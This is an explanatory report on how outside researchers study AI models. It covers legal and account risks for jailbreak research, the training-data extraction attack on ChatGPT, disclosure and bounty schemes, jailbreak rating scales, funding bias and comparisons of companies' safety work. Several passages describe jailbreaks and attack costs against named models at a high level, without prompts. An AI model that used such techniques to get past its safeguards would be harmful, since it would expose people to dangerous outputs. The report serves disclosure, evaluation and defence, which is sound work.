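Researchers with a grant to pay for queries still need the company's permission to make them. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that leading companies' terms of service prohibited research into most sensitive flaws, including jailbreaks. The companies meant these terms to deter criminals, but could also use them to close researchers' accounts. The paper's 23 authors knew of account suspensions by OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney during public-interest research. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, gave no reason for repeatedly suspending an artist who had documented its "visual plagiarism problem".

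This evidence came from the authors' own experience and informal talks with colleagues, so it doesn't show how common suspensions were. It also left out people whom the terms had already deterred. Some who went ahead chose milder attacks to avoid trouble. Many studied Meta's Llama models, which they could download and run without an account, or OpenAI's models, for which enforcement was often lax. Public knowledge of AI flaws therefore depends partly on which companies' models are easiest to study.

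Researchers also risked being sued. US law lets companies sue people who access a computer without authorisation or bypass technical protections on copyrighted work, and it isn't clear how these rules apply to a prompt worded to get past a model's safeguards. Several developers promised not to sue good-faith researchers, but these promises mainly covered traditional security problems such as breaking into accounts. Meta and Anthropic also reserved the right to decide alone who had acted in good faith.

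Customers see only the finished product. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the product's filters can hide what the underlying model can do, and that query limits can make results statistically unreliable. By the time outsiders find a dangerous ability in a released model, other customers may already have used that ability.

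Researchers who find a flaw have to work out whom to tell. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, run by developers, security organisations and incident databases. Only three let people report anonymously. The forms had between seven and 53 fields. Many researchers didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels. Recipients rarely pass reports on, so a researcher whose technique works on five companies' models may have to fill in five different forms.

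### The training data in ChatGPT

On 11 July 2023, researchers from Google DeepMind and five universities discovered a way to make ChatGPT reproduce text from its training data. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) report recovering more than 10,000 passages with $200 worth of queries and estimate that a larger budget would yield over ten times as much. The text included people's email addresses, birth dates and phone numbers, according to the technology news site Neowin.

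The team told OpenAI on 30 August, seven weeks after the discovery. It then waited 90 days, a standard period in computer security, and published on 28 November. The 90-day limit gave OpenAI time to fix the flaw without letting it keep the finding quiet indefinitely. The flaw was already partly public, though, because several other people had independently noticed the same odd behaviour in early August and at least one had posted about it, without realising that the text came from the training data.

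The Decoder reported that, according to the team, OpenAI had mitigated the flaw after working with them, but a test by the outlet's journalist through Microsoft's cloud service suggested that the fix was only partial. 404 Media reported that within about a week of publication, people who tried the technique in ChatGPT were also getting a warning that they might be breaking its rules. Neowin noted that OpenAI's terms did not explicitly prohibit the technique.

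The finding passes the decision test, because the warning targeted the team's exact technique and OpenAI had little other reason to add it. But the warning blocked only one way of exposing the problem. Nasr and colleagues had shown that training a model to act as a chat assistant can hide memorised text without removing it. The warning also meant that researchers who tested the fix could be accused of misconduct.

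The cost of queries clearly did not hold this research back. The team had salaries, plenty of computing power and well-known employers, one of them a competitor of OpenAI. A student with the same finding could have afforded the $200 but might have struggled to get a reply.

### Protection for good-faith research

In March 2024 Longpre and colleagues asked companies for two promises, which they called a legal and a technical safe harbor. Under the legal safe harbor, a company would promise not to sue researchers who follow published rules. Those rules would require researchers to test only permitted systems, leave other people's data alone, report flaws promptly and keep the details private for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The company would not be the sole judge of whether they had acted in good faith. Under the technical safe harbor, the company would promise not to penalise these researchers'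 accounts, and to restore any account it had closed by mistake. Neither promise protects anyone from criminal law, so a researcher who got a model to produce illegal images could still face prosecution.

Criminals might claim to be researchers, but under the paper's proposal, protection would depend on what people did, and anyone who broke the rules would lose it. Universities or other trusted bodies could also vet researchers in advance and take responsibility for their queries. The University of Michigan had already played a similar role for research on Meta's social media data.

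The first answer protects researchers from lawsuits better than from account suspensions. A court can decide a year later whether somebody acted in good faith, but a company that sees a customer extracting instructions for a weapon has to act at once. Vetting researchers in advance would solve this problem, but they would still need an invitation, from a university instead of the company they want to study.

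OpenAI extended its protection to academic research on model safety after reading an early draft of the proposal, though the scope remained ambiguous. This change did not become common practice. Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (August 2026) that probing for harmful answers still violated developers' usage policies and that legal protection might not clearly apply. Brundage and colleagues also want safe harbors, but only for researchers and auditors who follow established good practice.

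### Bounties with conditions

In 2023, the leading companies promised the White House that they would offer bounties or similar schemes. Three years later, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, only OpenAI and Anthropic had any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Both pay for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but researchers must first be accepted into the programme and sign a confidentiality agreement. Under Anthropic's agreement, participants need the company's express consent to disclose any flaw, even one it has fixed. OpenAI's agreement covers all findings and communications. It's unclear whether participants may warn a second company that the same technique works on its model.

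Secrecy is reasonable until a company has fixed the flaw, and some of the model's answers would remain dangerous even afterwards, but neither justifies hiding that the flaw existed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that agreements should keep full prompts and harmful answers secret but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. Researchers could also tell governments and other affected developers. Both authors look for jailbreaks or run teams that do, so they would benefit from better terms, but the existing terms are documented.

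Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes. Google argues that fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines, and it relies on the feedback buttons in its products. Those buttons let a user complain about an answer but not explain the method that produced it. Google's argument is hard to reconcile with the fixes that OpenAI and Anthropic made, some within days, after reports from government testers.

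SpaceXAI provides an email address for reporting model problems. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent that address evidence of a universal jailbreak, including redacted step-by-step guidance on making a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply. He and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits may discourage companies from answering, since a reply would help prove that the company knew of the danger. That is plausible, but an understaffed safety team could also explain the lack of a personal reply.

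Anthropic has also opened a much less restrictive channel for reporting cybersecurity jailbreaks in Claude Fable 5. Anyone can submit a report without signing a confidentiality agreement, publish it once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and tell other affected companies. Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports. It set up the channel after an alleged jailbreak led to the US government's June restrictions on Fable 5. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference between Anthropic's two programmes to this outside pressure. The subject matter may also explain some of the difference, because nobody can withdraw a weapon recipe after publication the way a company can patch faulty software.

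### One report for several companies

Longpre and colleagues' 2026 paper also introduces FLARE-AI, a tool that sends one report to many recipients. The tool accepts reports of every kind of flaw, including those that have not yet caused harm, following the earlier paper *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). The reporter first answers whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could deliberately exploit it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the tool directs the reporter to the proper authorities, because even holding the evidence may be a crime.

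Other reports need only six fields, though reporters can fill in up to 30. The tool turns the answers into a file that computers can sort, and the reporter chooses which developers, security agencies and databases get it. By default the tool keeps no copy, so there is no central store of unfixed flaws for attackers to steal.

The team consulted 49 experts, including nine at AI developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped shape the tool, and several of the organisations involved have agreed to connect to it. The researchers had not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes. The tool can deliver a report to SpaceXAI but can't compel the company to respond.

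For this reason Barton-Cooper and Gleave also want an independent clearing house, modelled on a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has coordinated the repair of software flaws since 1988. It would grade each jailbreak, notify every affected developer and the relevant authorities at the same time, and set a deadline after which the researcher could publish. Developers would pay for the rewards. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) suggests that organisations could subscribe to topics, so that Meta, for example, would automatically receive reports about its Llama models. A clearing house couldn't force companies to fix flaws either, but it could publish how long each company took to fix them.

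The largest companies already have a private agreement to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. The Frontier Model Forum announced this agreement among its members on 28 March 2025, according to its *Publications*. A report to one member could therefore reach the others, but the public can't tell how often this happens. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave have asked for figures on how much members use the agreement.

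### Credits and levels of access

Some companies offer researchers credits for free or subsidised use of their models, or special access programmes. In 2024 Longpre and colleagues welcomed these but reported that applicants often heard nothing back, and that researchers thought it helped to know somebody at OpenAI. Credits help with large studies, which can need millions of queries, but the company decides who gets them and can close the account that holds them.

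Some questions can't be answered without access to the inside of a model. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts. A researcher who asks 100 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it, but could calculate the chance of that answer directly if they could read the probability the model assigns to each word. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access so that developers and evaluators can say precisely what they are offering or asking for.

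| Level | Access to the model | Information about the model | When it might be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Ask questions and read the answers | Minimal | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | See some internal data, such as word probabilities | Substantial | Models with a significant jump in ability |
| AL3 | Examine all the internal workings and retrain the model | Comprehensive | Models whose release depends on the results |

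Charnock and colleagues believe the levels match three standards of "appropriate" access that the EU's code of practice includes but doesn't define in practical terms. They also consider how much time evaluators get. Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, which was too little time to design new tests and repeat the ones that went wrong.

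Companies have good reasons to be cautious about giving evaluators access. An evaluator with a model that lacks safeguards could use it to plan a cyberattack, and one who knows how the safety filters work could leak their weaknesses. The probabilities a model assigns to words can reveal its size and design, which are trade secrets. An evaluator who works for several developers might accidentally carry one company's methods to another. Supervising evaluators also takes time from staff who may already be busy preparing a release.

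Charnock and colleagues answer that other industries manage similar risks. A company can let evaluators examine a model through a controlled connection without handing over the weights, give them temporary accounts that record everything they do, and show them sensitive documents only on its premises. Standard terms would save negotiation, and one employee could handle all requests. These are good answers for a few evaluators under contract, but they don't help a researcher the company has never met. The more elaborate technical protections are also still too slow and cumbersome for routine use on large models.

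### A shared scale for jailbreaks

When a researcher reports a jailbreak, the company usually decides how serious it is, often using criteria it doesn't publish. The company has reason to play the problem down, since it may have advertised how well its model resists attack. The US government's action against Fable 5 showed that the lack of agreed criteria can hurt companies too, because officials may treat a narrow jailbreak as an emergency.

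Anthropic published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks at the start of July 2026, when it made Fable 5 available again (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*). In November the Frontier Model Forum released its own scale, described in *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) compares the Forum's scale to the system security staff use to rate ordinary software flaws. The Forum doesn't say it started from Anthropic's draft, but the four categories in the two scales are nearly the same.

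| Forum's category | Closest measure in Anthropic's draft | What Anthropic's measure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have |
| Capability scope | Breadth of capability gain | How many targets or kinds of attack it works for |
| Ease of deployment | Ease of weaponization | How little effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack |
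| Ease of discovery | Discoverability | How easily attackers could obtain the technique |

Anthropic adds the four scores to get a level from 0 to 4, with each level meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors can raise the result if the sum understates the danger, but they can't lower it. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new gets 0, whatever its other scores. Anthropic uses the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that let a model find it in December 2021, before other tools could, would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score 0 today because every security scanner detects the flaw.

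Security experts at the Forum's member companies helped its staff write the framework. Amazon and Google DeepMind say they contributed, and Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI have endorsed it. The Forum calls this first version preliminary. It plans to check whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings, which is the right test for such a scale. It will also accept public comments until 21 December 2026, but it will consult its members when considering them, so the companies whose safeguards outsiders have bypassed will have the most say in how to rate those outsiders' findings.

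Still, researchers now have a published scale they can use to score their own findings and challenge a company that rates them lower. Barton-Cooper and Gleave had asked in August for public criteria and a way to appeal to an independent expert. The Forum's announcement doesn't mention appeals or require members to use the framework.

The discoverability score in Anthropic's draft could also work against careful researchers. A jailbreak gets the full score if it is already public, and zero if a trusted reporter has kept it confidential. This makes sense as a measure of immediate danger. But if a company used the total score to set rewards or decide what to fix first, a researcher who posted a jailbreak online could get a faster response than one who reported it privately. The Forum could prevent this by rating how dangerous a jailbreak would be if it became public, separately from how widely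 it has already spread.

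## Who pays, and whether it bends the findings

Outside research on AI safety relies mainly on donations, and more than half of the money comes through one funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Most of the money it gives away comes from the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*.

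The AI Safety Fund's $12 million is small by comparison. The fund has named no grantees in 2026 and appears to be winding down, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a survey by Manifund, a platform that also makes grants.

### The payers and their budgets

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1bn | Its own forecast |
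| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | Manifund's estimate, from $130m or more in grants under preparation in June |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | A target in hiring material it has since removed |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | The most it plans to give, across all its causes |
| Astralis Foundation | Not given | $100m | A plan in a job advertisement |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m | Its recommendations for the year's main round |
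| Seven smaller funders | $32m | $138m | Mostly estimates |

These figures add up to roughly $566 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. The totals count some money twice, because Coefficient gives to other funders on the list, and they include training courses and policy work as well as research. Manifund calculated its 2025 figure for Coefficient by adding up two public lists of grants, whereas Coefficient's own figure of $351 million covers a narrower set of programmes.

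Developers spend far more than Manifund. In their company accounts for 2025, Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Meta reported capital spending of about $91 billion and $72 billion, together nearly 290 times Manifund's total for that year. These figures cover every data centre, including those for search and advertising. Developers' spending on their own safety research would be a better comparison, but they don't publish it in a comparable form.

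Manifund's totals exclude government spending, which is hard to add because much of it pays governments' own testers. The US military research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation offer university teams about $1.5 million each for a year's work on understanding and controlling AI. Britain's Alignment Project combines government, philanthropic and company money. Donors also pay for some official testing. Besides its grant to FAR.AI, Founders Pledge gave the nonprofit Apart Research $200,000 for manipulation tests that the EU's AI Office needed before its enforcement powers began in August.

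### What became of the developers' own schemes

In December 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment Fast Grants, a $10 million program for outside research on controlling AI systems more capable than people. Eric Schmidt helped pay for it. Universities, nonprofits and individuals could apply for between $100,000 and $2 million. Five months later OpenAI broke up the internal team whose work the grants were meant to complement.

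In July 2024, Anthropic's *A new initiative for developing third-party model evaluations* offered to pay outsiders to build tests. It listed the dangers the company wanted tested but gave no total budget. Some of the tests were meant to determine which of Anthropic's own safety levels a model needed. Anthropic was likely to use the tests because it had asked for them, but this also meant it had chosen what they would measure.

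Neither scheme has a direct successor. Both companies now contribute to the Alignment Project, and Anthropic hires some of its evaluators. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, has far more to give than the 2023 scheme did. But as of 1 November 2026, safety researchers had no way to apply to it, and it hadn't published the list of grants it was finalising in June.

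### How money can distort honest research

A funder can shape what the public learns without anyone faking a result, most simply by choosing which questions to fund. The AI Safety Fund's first round, for example, excluded models that companies kept for internal use, like the one behind most of the attack on Hugging Face. Funders with no products to sell can choose differently. *Foundational Research Grants*, a programme at Georgetown University's CSET, paid Stanford researchers to study what access an auditor needs, and has an open call for research on the risks of models that companies use internally.

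A funder can also bias the evidence through its choice of grantees. Suppose ten teams study whether a company's filter works. Five use mild attacks and usually find that it works, while the other five use harsh attacks and usually find that it fails. If the company funds only the first five, the published evidence will be too favourable even if every paper is honest. Safety philanthropy has a milder version of this problem because its funders often look for people they already trust. FAR.AI distributes $12 million from Open Philanthropy but considers only researchers nominated by experts because it has too few staff to assess more, according to its *Grantmaking* page. At Coefficient, a typical grant needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. This is fast, but it gives a few people a lot of influence over which ideas get tested.

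Companies can influence research without paying for it, by controlling access and by delaying or cutting what researchers publish. Researchers who hope to be invited back may also soften their language, a pressure the investigators at OpenAI acknowledged.

The hope of another grant influences researchers in the same way, and philanthropists can withhold grants too. In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a recommended grant because its donors objected to a researcher's public statements. The donors were free to do this, and their objection may have been reasonable, but other applicants will have noticed that public statements can lose them a grant.

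Philanthropic money may also bias findings, in the opposite direction from company money. A donor who fears catastrophe tends to pay for research on catastrophe, and an alarming result may help a team raise its next budget. The novice laboratory trial is some evidence against a strong effect, since its funders included a biosecurity charity and its main result was that AI had made no clear difference.

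### Drugs, tobacco and car exhaust

Medicine has the best measurements of sponsorship bias. Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017), in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the treatment worked (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37). If 50 of 100 independent studies were favourable, one would expect about 64 of 100 sponsored ones to be.

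Poor technique doesn't seem to explain the gap. The sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most standard checks of quality, and better on blinding (keeping people from knowing who received which treatment). But a company can favour its own drug by comparing it with a weak competitor, or by giving the competitor at an unsuitable dose. *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (Heres and colleagues, 2006) examined trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs directly, and found that about nine in ten of the sponsored ones favoured the sponsor's product. These drugs cannot all be better than one another, so the design or reporting of the trials must have affected the results.

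Companies can also leave bad results unpublished. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials* (Turner and colleagues, 2008) compared the US drug regulator's assessments of 74 registered trials with what appeared in journals. The regulator judged 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the other 36, 22 were never published, and 11 were published in a form that made them look positive. As a result, 94% of the published trials appeared positive, while the regulator had judged only 51% of all 74 positive.

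The tobacco industry shows how sound research can still mislead the public. In 1954 American cigarette companies set up what became the Council for Tobacco Research. It gave around $300 million to more than 1,000 scientists, and a board of outside scientists reviewed most of its grants. Much of the money went to research on the general biology of disease, which could produce good papers without testing whether cigarettes were dangerous. The companies could cite this research as a sign that the question was still open. When Cummings and colleagues (1991) surveyed scientists the council was funding, more than 90% said smoking was an addiction that caused serious, often fatal diseases.

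The companies' lawyers selected a separate set of "special projects" without going through the scientific board. The industry also paid some of the people who summarised the evidence. Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero (1998) collected 106 review articles on passive smoking. Of the 31 whose authors had ties to the tobacco industry, 29 concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75. The quality of the articles did not explain the difference.

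Industry money need not bias the findings, as the Health Effects Institute in Boston shows. Since 1980 it has studied air pollution with money from carmakers and the US Environmental Protection Agency, which were to pay equal shares. The funders don't pick the researchers. One committee of scientists selects and oversees the studies, and a second committee, which had no part in choosing them, reviews the results. The institute publishes its findings whichever side they help.

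In the late 1990s, industry groups attacked two large studies that linked fine particles in the air to early death, because the government had used them to justify stricter limits. The institute had a new team reanalyse the original data. In the first study, the death rate was 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted one, and the new team found 28%. In the second, the figure rose from 17% to 18%. Two years later, researchers found that a software setting had inflated the results of another study the institute had funded. Correcting it cut the estimated daily effect of pollution on deaths by about a third, and the institute published the lower figure.

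The institute's two funders wanted different answers, and each could expect the other to object to a biased study, though one institute can't show that joint funding always works. The four companies behind the AI Safety Fund compete for customers but share an interest in avoiding expensive rules, and no regulator paid half the cost. The Alignment Project, run by a government institute, more closely resembles the first institute, but its funders have no comparable dispute to settle.

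### What researchers have measured in AI

Nobody appears to have compared the conclusions of many company-funded and independent AI safety studies of the same question, as Lundh and colleagues did for medicine. Existing studies measure how much industry money there is and which papers get attention. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, 2025) analysed about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022. From 2018 to 2022, 12% of industry-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of those with none. Industry-funded papers were also more insular and more likely to cite recent work.

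The citation gap doesn't prove bias, because companies may fund better researchers or give them more computing power. It does mean that company-funded work has an outsized influence on what other researchers read. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) found a conflict of interest in about one in three peer-reviewed papers on language technology, but explicitly left open whether the conflicts affected the results.

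A study like the medical ones would be difficult to do on frontier AI today because models change within months, developers often run different versions of a test, and companies usually choose which groups get the best access. The medical evidence is therefore a reason for caution about AI research, but the figure of 1.27 can't be assumed to apply there.

### Rules that protect independence

| Protection | Example | What it leaves open |
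|---|---|---|
| No money from AI companies | METR | Free use of models and the hope of future access |
| No shares in the company and no dependence on it | Anthropic's rule for evaluators | The company may still pay the evaluator |
| One funder's seat among ten on an advisory board | The novice laboratory trial | Informal influence over the design |
| Registering the main measure in advance | The novice laboratory trial | The choice of question |
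| No company veto over publication | METR at Anthropic | Redactions and softer wording |
| A shared fund run by a government body | The Alignment Project | Payers can decline to contribute again |

METR has the strictest rule on payment. It takes no money from AI companies and can't accept donations made by or at the direction of frontier company employees, according to METR's *Why donate?*. Its supporters include foundations, pooled funds, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street and Britain's AI Security Institute, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the EU's AI Office. The rule has become stricter since METR's head, Beth Barnes, described a policy that allowed gifts from employees of AI companies, provided they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of METR's funding.

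Companies still give METR free use of their models, which METR calls significant. A donor could replace the money this saves, but not the access. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR fails the standard accountants have to meet, and quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to people at AI companies. Such ties are hard to avoid in a small field, where the people best able to examine a frontier model have often worked with those who build them, but they are still a good reason to have some evaluators from outside that circle.

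Anthropic has a looser rule. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it asks that evaluators hold no shares in the company they assess and don't depend on it financially or operationally. This allows payment, and Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture to place evaluators inside the company. Stanciuc reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) that Anthropic said pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture is large enough to easily afford losing one client's fee, but it also has a commercial partnership with Anthropic to help businesses use Claude, which could be worth more to it than the fee.

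The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, has written a common standard for independence. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) identifies several gaps. The employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Bak-Coleman is a harsh critic who regards claims that AI will destroy humanity as the work of cranks, but the gaps don't depend on that view. The forum could easily close some of the gaps, for example by requiring evaluators to disclose job offers and wait a year before joining a company they had assessed.

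Preregistration has the best evidence behind it. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) studied large heart disease trials supported by the US government. Researchers had to start registering their main measure in advance in 2000. Of the trials published before then, 17 of 30 (57%) found a significant benefit, compared with 2 of 25 (8%) published afterwards. Other things changed over those years, including the quality of the standard care that new treatments had to beat, but the drop is large. It occurred even though company funding was not the main problem, because researchers like positive results too.

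Disclosure is easier than any of these measures, but weaker. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists every gift of $70,000 or more, including $22.7 million from Coefficient in October 2026. Readers can see that the group relies heavily on one donor, but they can't tell from this whether that donor's money changed a particular estimate.

### Donations that depend on AI companies' success

Redwood Research, which helped investigate OpenAI's agents, has a less obvious tie to the industry. Stan (2026) writes in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient. Days later, Coefficient wrote that its staff had recommended more than $70 million over two years. Both figures may describe the same support, since $70 million over two years is $35 million a year, but neither source explains the difference. Either way, Redwood can publish a report that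 embarrasses OpenAI without losing its main source of income.

The donors behind such grants often have past investments in AI companies. Jaan Tallinn, who pays for much of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's giving, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. Anthropic's announcement also named Moskovitz, Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, now called Macroscopic, as investors. The money behind four funders on Manifund's list therefore came from early investors in a company their grantees study, though the 2021 investments don't show what these investors own today. Coefficient has since tried to avoid this problem by giving the shares from its new investments in AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation by default.

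Much more of this money is coming. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, raising $81.3 billion, about 44 times what Manifund's funders expect to give to AI safety this year. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes three sources of future donations. Anthropic has put 5% of its shares, worth about $74 billion on 23 November, into a fund for public benefit. Employees have pledged an estimated $23 billion in shares, and the company matches each share they give with up to three more. Its seven founders have pledged 80% of their holdings, worth $112 billion at the offering price, but these pledges aren't legally binding.

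Most of this will go to other causes, such as global health, and little of it is available yet. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). Still, within three trading sessions, a fall in the share price cut the estimated combined value of the company fund, the employees' pledges and Anthropic's matching shares by $12 billion, more than six times the total safety funding expected this year.

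People who study AI companies may come to depend on those companies doing well if their donors' wealth is tied to AI. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that the donors Tallinn and Moskovitz are heavily exposed to AI. A single critical report is unlikely to move a share price enough to affect its author's budget, so the direct incentive to stay quiet is probably weak. Friendships and shared assumptions between donors and companies could have more influence on findings. A crash in AI share prices is the more serious danger, because donations could fall sharply just as companies cut their own safety staff. A commenter on Chen's questions replied that safety funding might matter less after a crash, presumably because AI would be advancing more slowly.

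Having several donors makes a group's funding more secure if they have different reasons to stop giving. Suppose a group has five equal donors, and each has a one-in-ten chance of stopping next year. If their decisions are unrelated, the chance of losing all five is one in 100,000. If all five hold the same shares and would stop after the same crash, the chance is one in ten.

A list of donors can therefore look more varied than it is. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and CSET among FAR.AI's main supporters. But Open Philanthropy paid for CSET's launch in 2019, and Moskovitz is now the second donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund and supplied $29 million of its latest $63 million round. Bak-Coleman makes a similar complaint in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) about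 the AI Evaluator Forum's members, many of which share donors, board members and former colleagues.

Some funders draw on varied sources. Astralis, for example, has more than a dozen donors and refuses money from major AI companies and their employees. METR's ban on gifts from AI company employees will matter more as those employees become rich, though it may not cover money they give to a pooled fund whose managers then choose METR. Even a complete ban would have limited effect on the field. If employees fund other safety groups, donors like Coefficient can move their own money to METR, which then benefits indirectly from the gifts it refused.

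A right to publish protects findings from interference by any donor, but it doesn't help studies that nobody would otherwise fund. Public money and donors outside the technology industry are most useful for those studies. Grants that run for several years, like Redwood's, also help protect research funding from a market crash, provided the donor has set the cash aside and isn't waiting to sell shares.

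## Whether standards rose, and whether research was the cause

Single cases can't show whether the whole industry has changed. Several outside groups now compare developers, but they grade different things. A company can raise its grade for written promises without doing anything new, and a careful company can get a poor grade for disclosure because it publishes little.

### Promises, disclosure and practice

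*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) grades the written promises in twelve developers' safety frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers work or worked at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management. They gave less credit for "we may" than for "we will". Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

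The low scores partly reflect demanding criteria, since aviation has had decades to develop its rules. But a company that copied the best existing promise on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap is widest in governance, where copying would earn 75% and the median company scores 20%. G42, an Emirati company, has the only well-defined management committee for AI risk. OpenAI has the best-described advisory group, and Microsoft makes the strongest commitment to internal audit. All three are described online and none depends on a scientific breakthrough, yet they haven't spread to other companies.

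All twelve companies scored zero on promising to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference. Anthropic has since given up any veto over METR's reports, so a company's practice can be better than its framework. It can also be worse, as when xAI promised in its framework to share test results and then released Grok 4 without a system card.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assesses what companies promise, disclose and do. For the July 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public evidence and a survey that five of the companies answered. Anthropic scored highest, with 2.66 out of 4.3 (a C+), and Mistral lowest, with 0.33 (an F). Of the eight companies also graded in December 2025, only Meta got a higher grade this time. OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek got lower grades, and the other three kept the same grade. The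 institute had added indicators on safety incidents and military work, so some companies may have lost marks without behaving any worse.

The longer trend is better for the leaders. In the first edition (2024), Anthropic got a C and five other companies got D+ or lower, according to the forum post *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. OpenAI and Google DeepMind were among the five and now have Cs. Meta has gone from an F to a D+. But Cumming (2025) reported in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* that the top companies were pulling further ahead of the rest.

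Disclosure rose and then fell. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of how much they reveal about their data, computing power, testing and users. The average score had risen from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, but it dropped to 40 in 2025. Part of the drop reflects changes to many of the indicators that year, but some companies did disclose less. AI21 Labs, for example, stopped publishing the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions behind its models.

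Developers differ most in how well their safeguards work in practice. In July 2026, FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* estimated what an attacker using FAR.AI's tools would spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. Covering every subject tested would cost $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and less than $300 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no such jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

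| Grader | What it grades | Best | Worst | Change between editions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stelling and colleagues, 2025 | Written promises | Anthropic, 34% | Cohere, 8% | Not comparable with SaferAI's 2024 edition, which covered more documents |
| Future of Life Institute, July 2026 | Promises, disclosure and practice | Anthropic, 2.66 | Mistral, 0.33 | One company up, four down, three unchanged |
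| Wan and colleagues, 2025 | Disclosure | IBM, 95 | xAI and Midjourney, 14 | Average of 37, then 58, then 40 |
| FAR.AI, July 2026 | Resistance to attack | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, over $14,000 | Grok 4.5, $58 | First edition |

Readers can compare newer models in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which has public reports on 78 models. Attackers seeking help with chemical weapons got past the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in 1.4% of single attempts, and past those of Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 5.7%. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 50% chance of succeeding at least once after about 50 tries on Astra or 12 on Neon. Even Astra's safeguards therefore offer limited protection by themselves.

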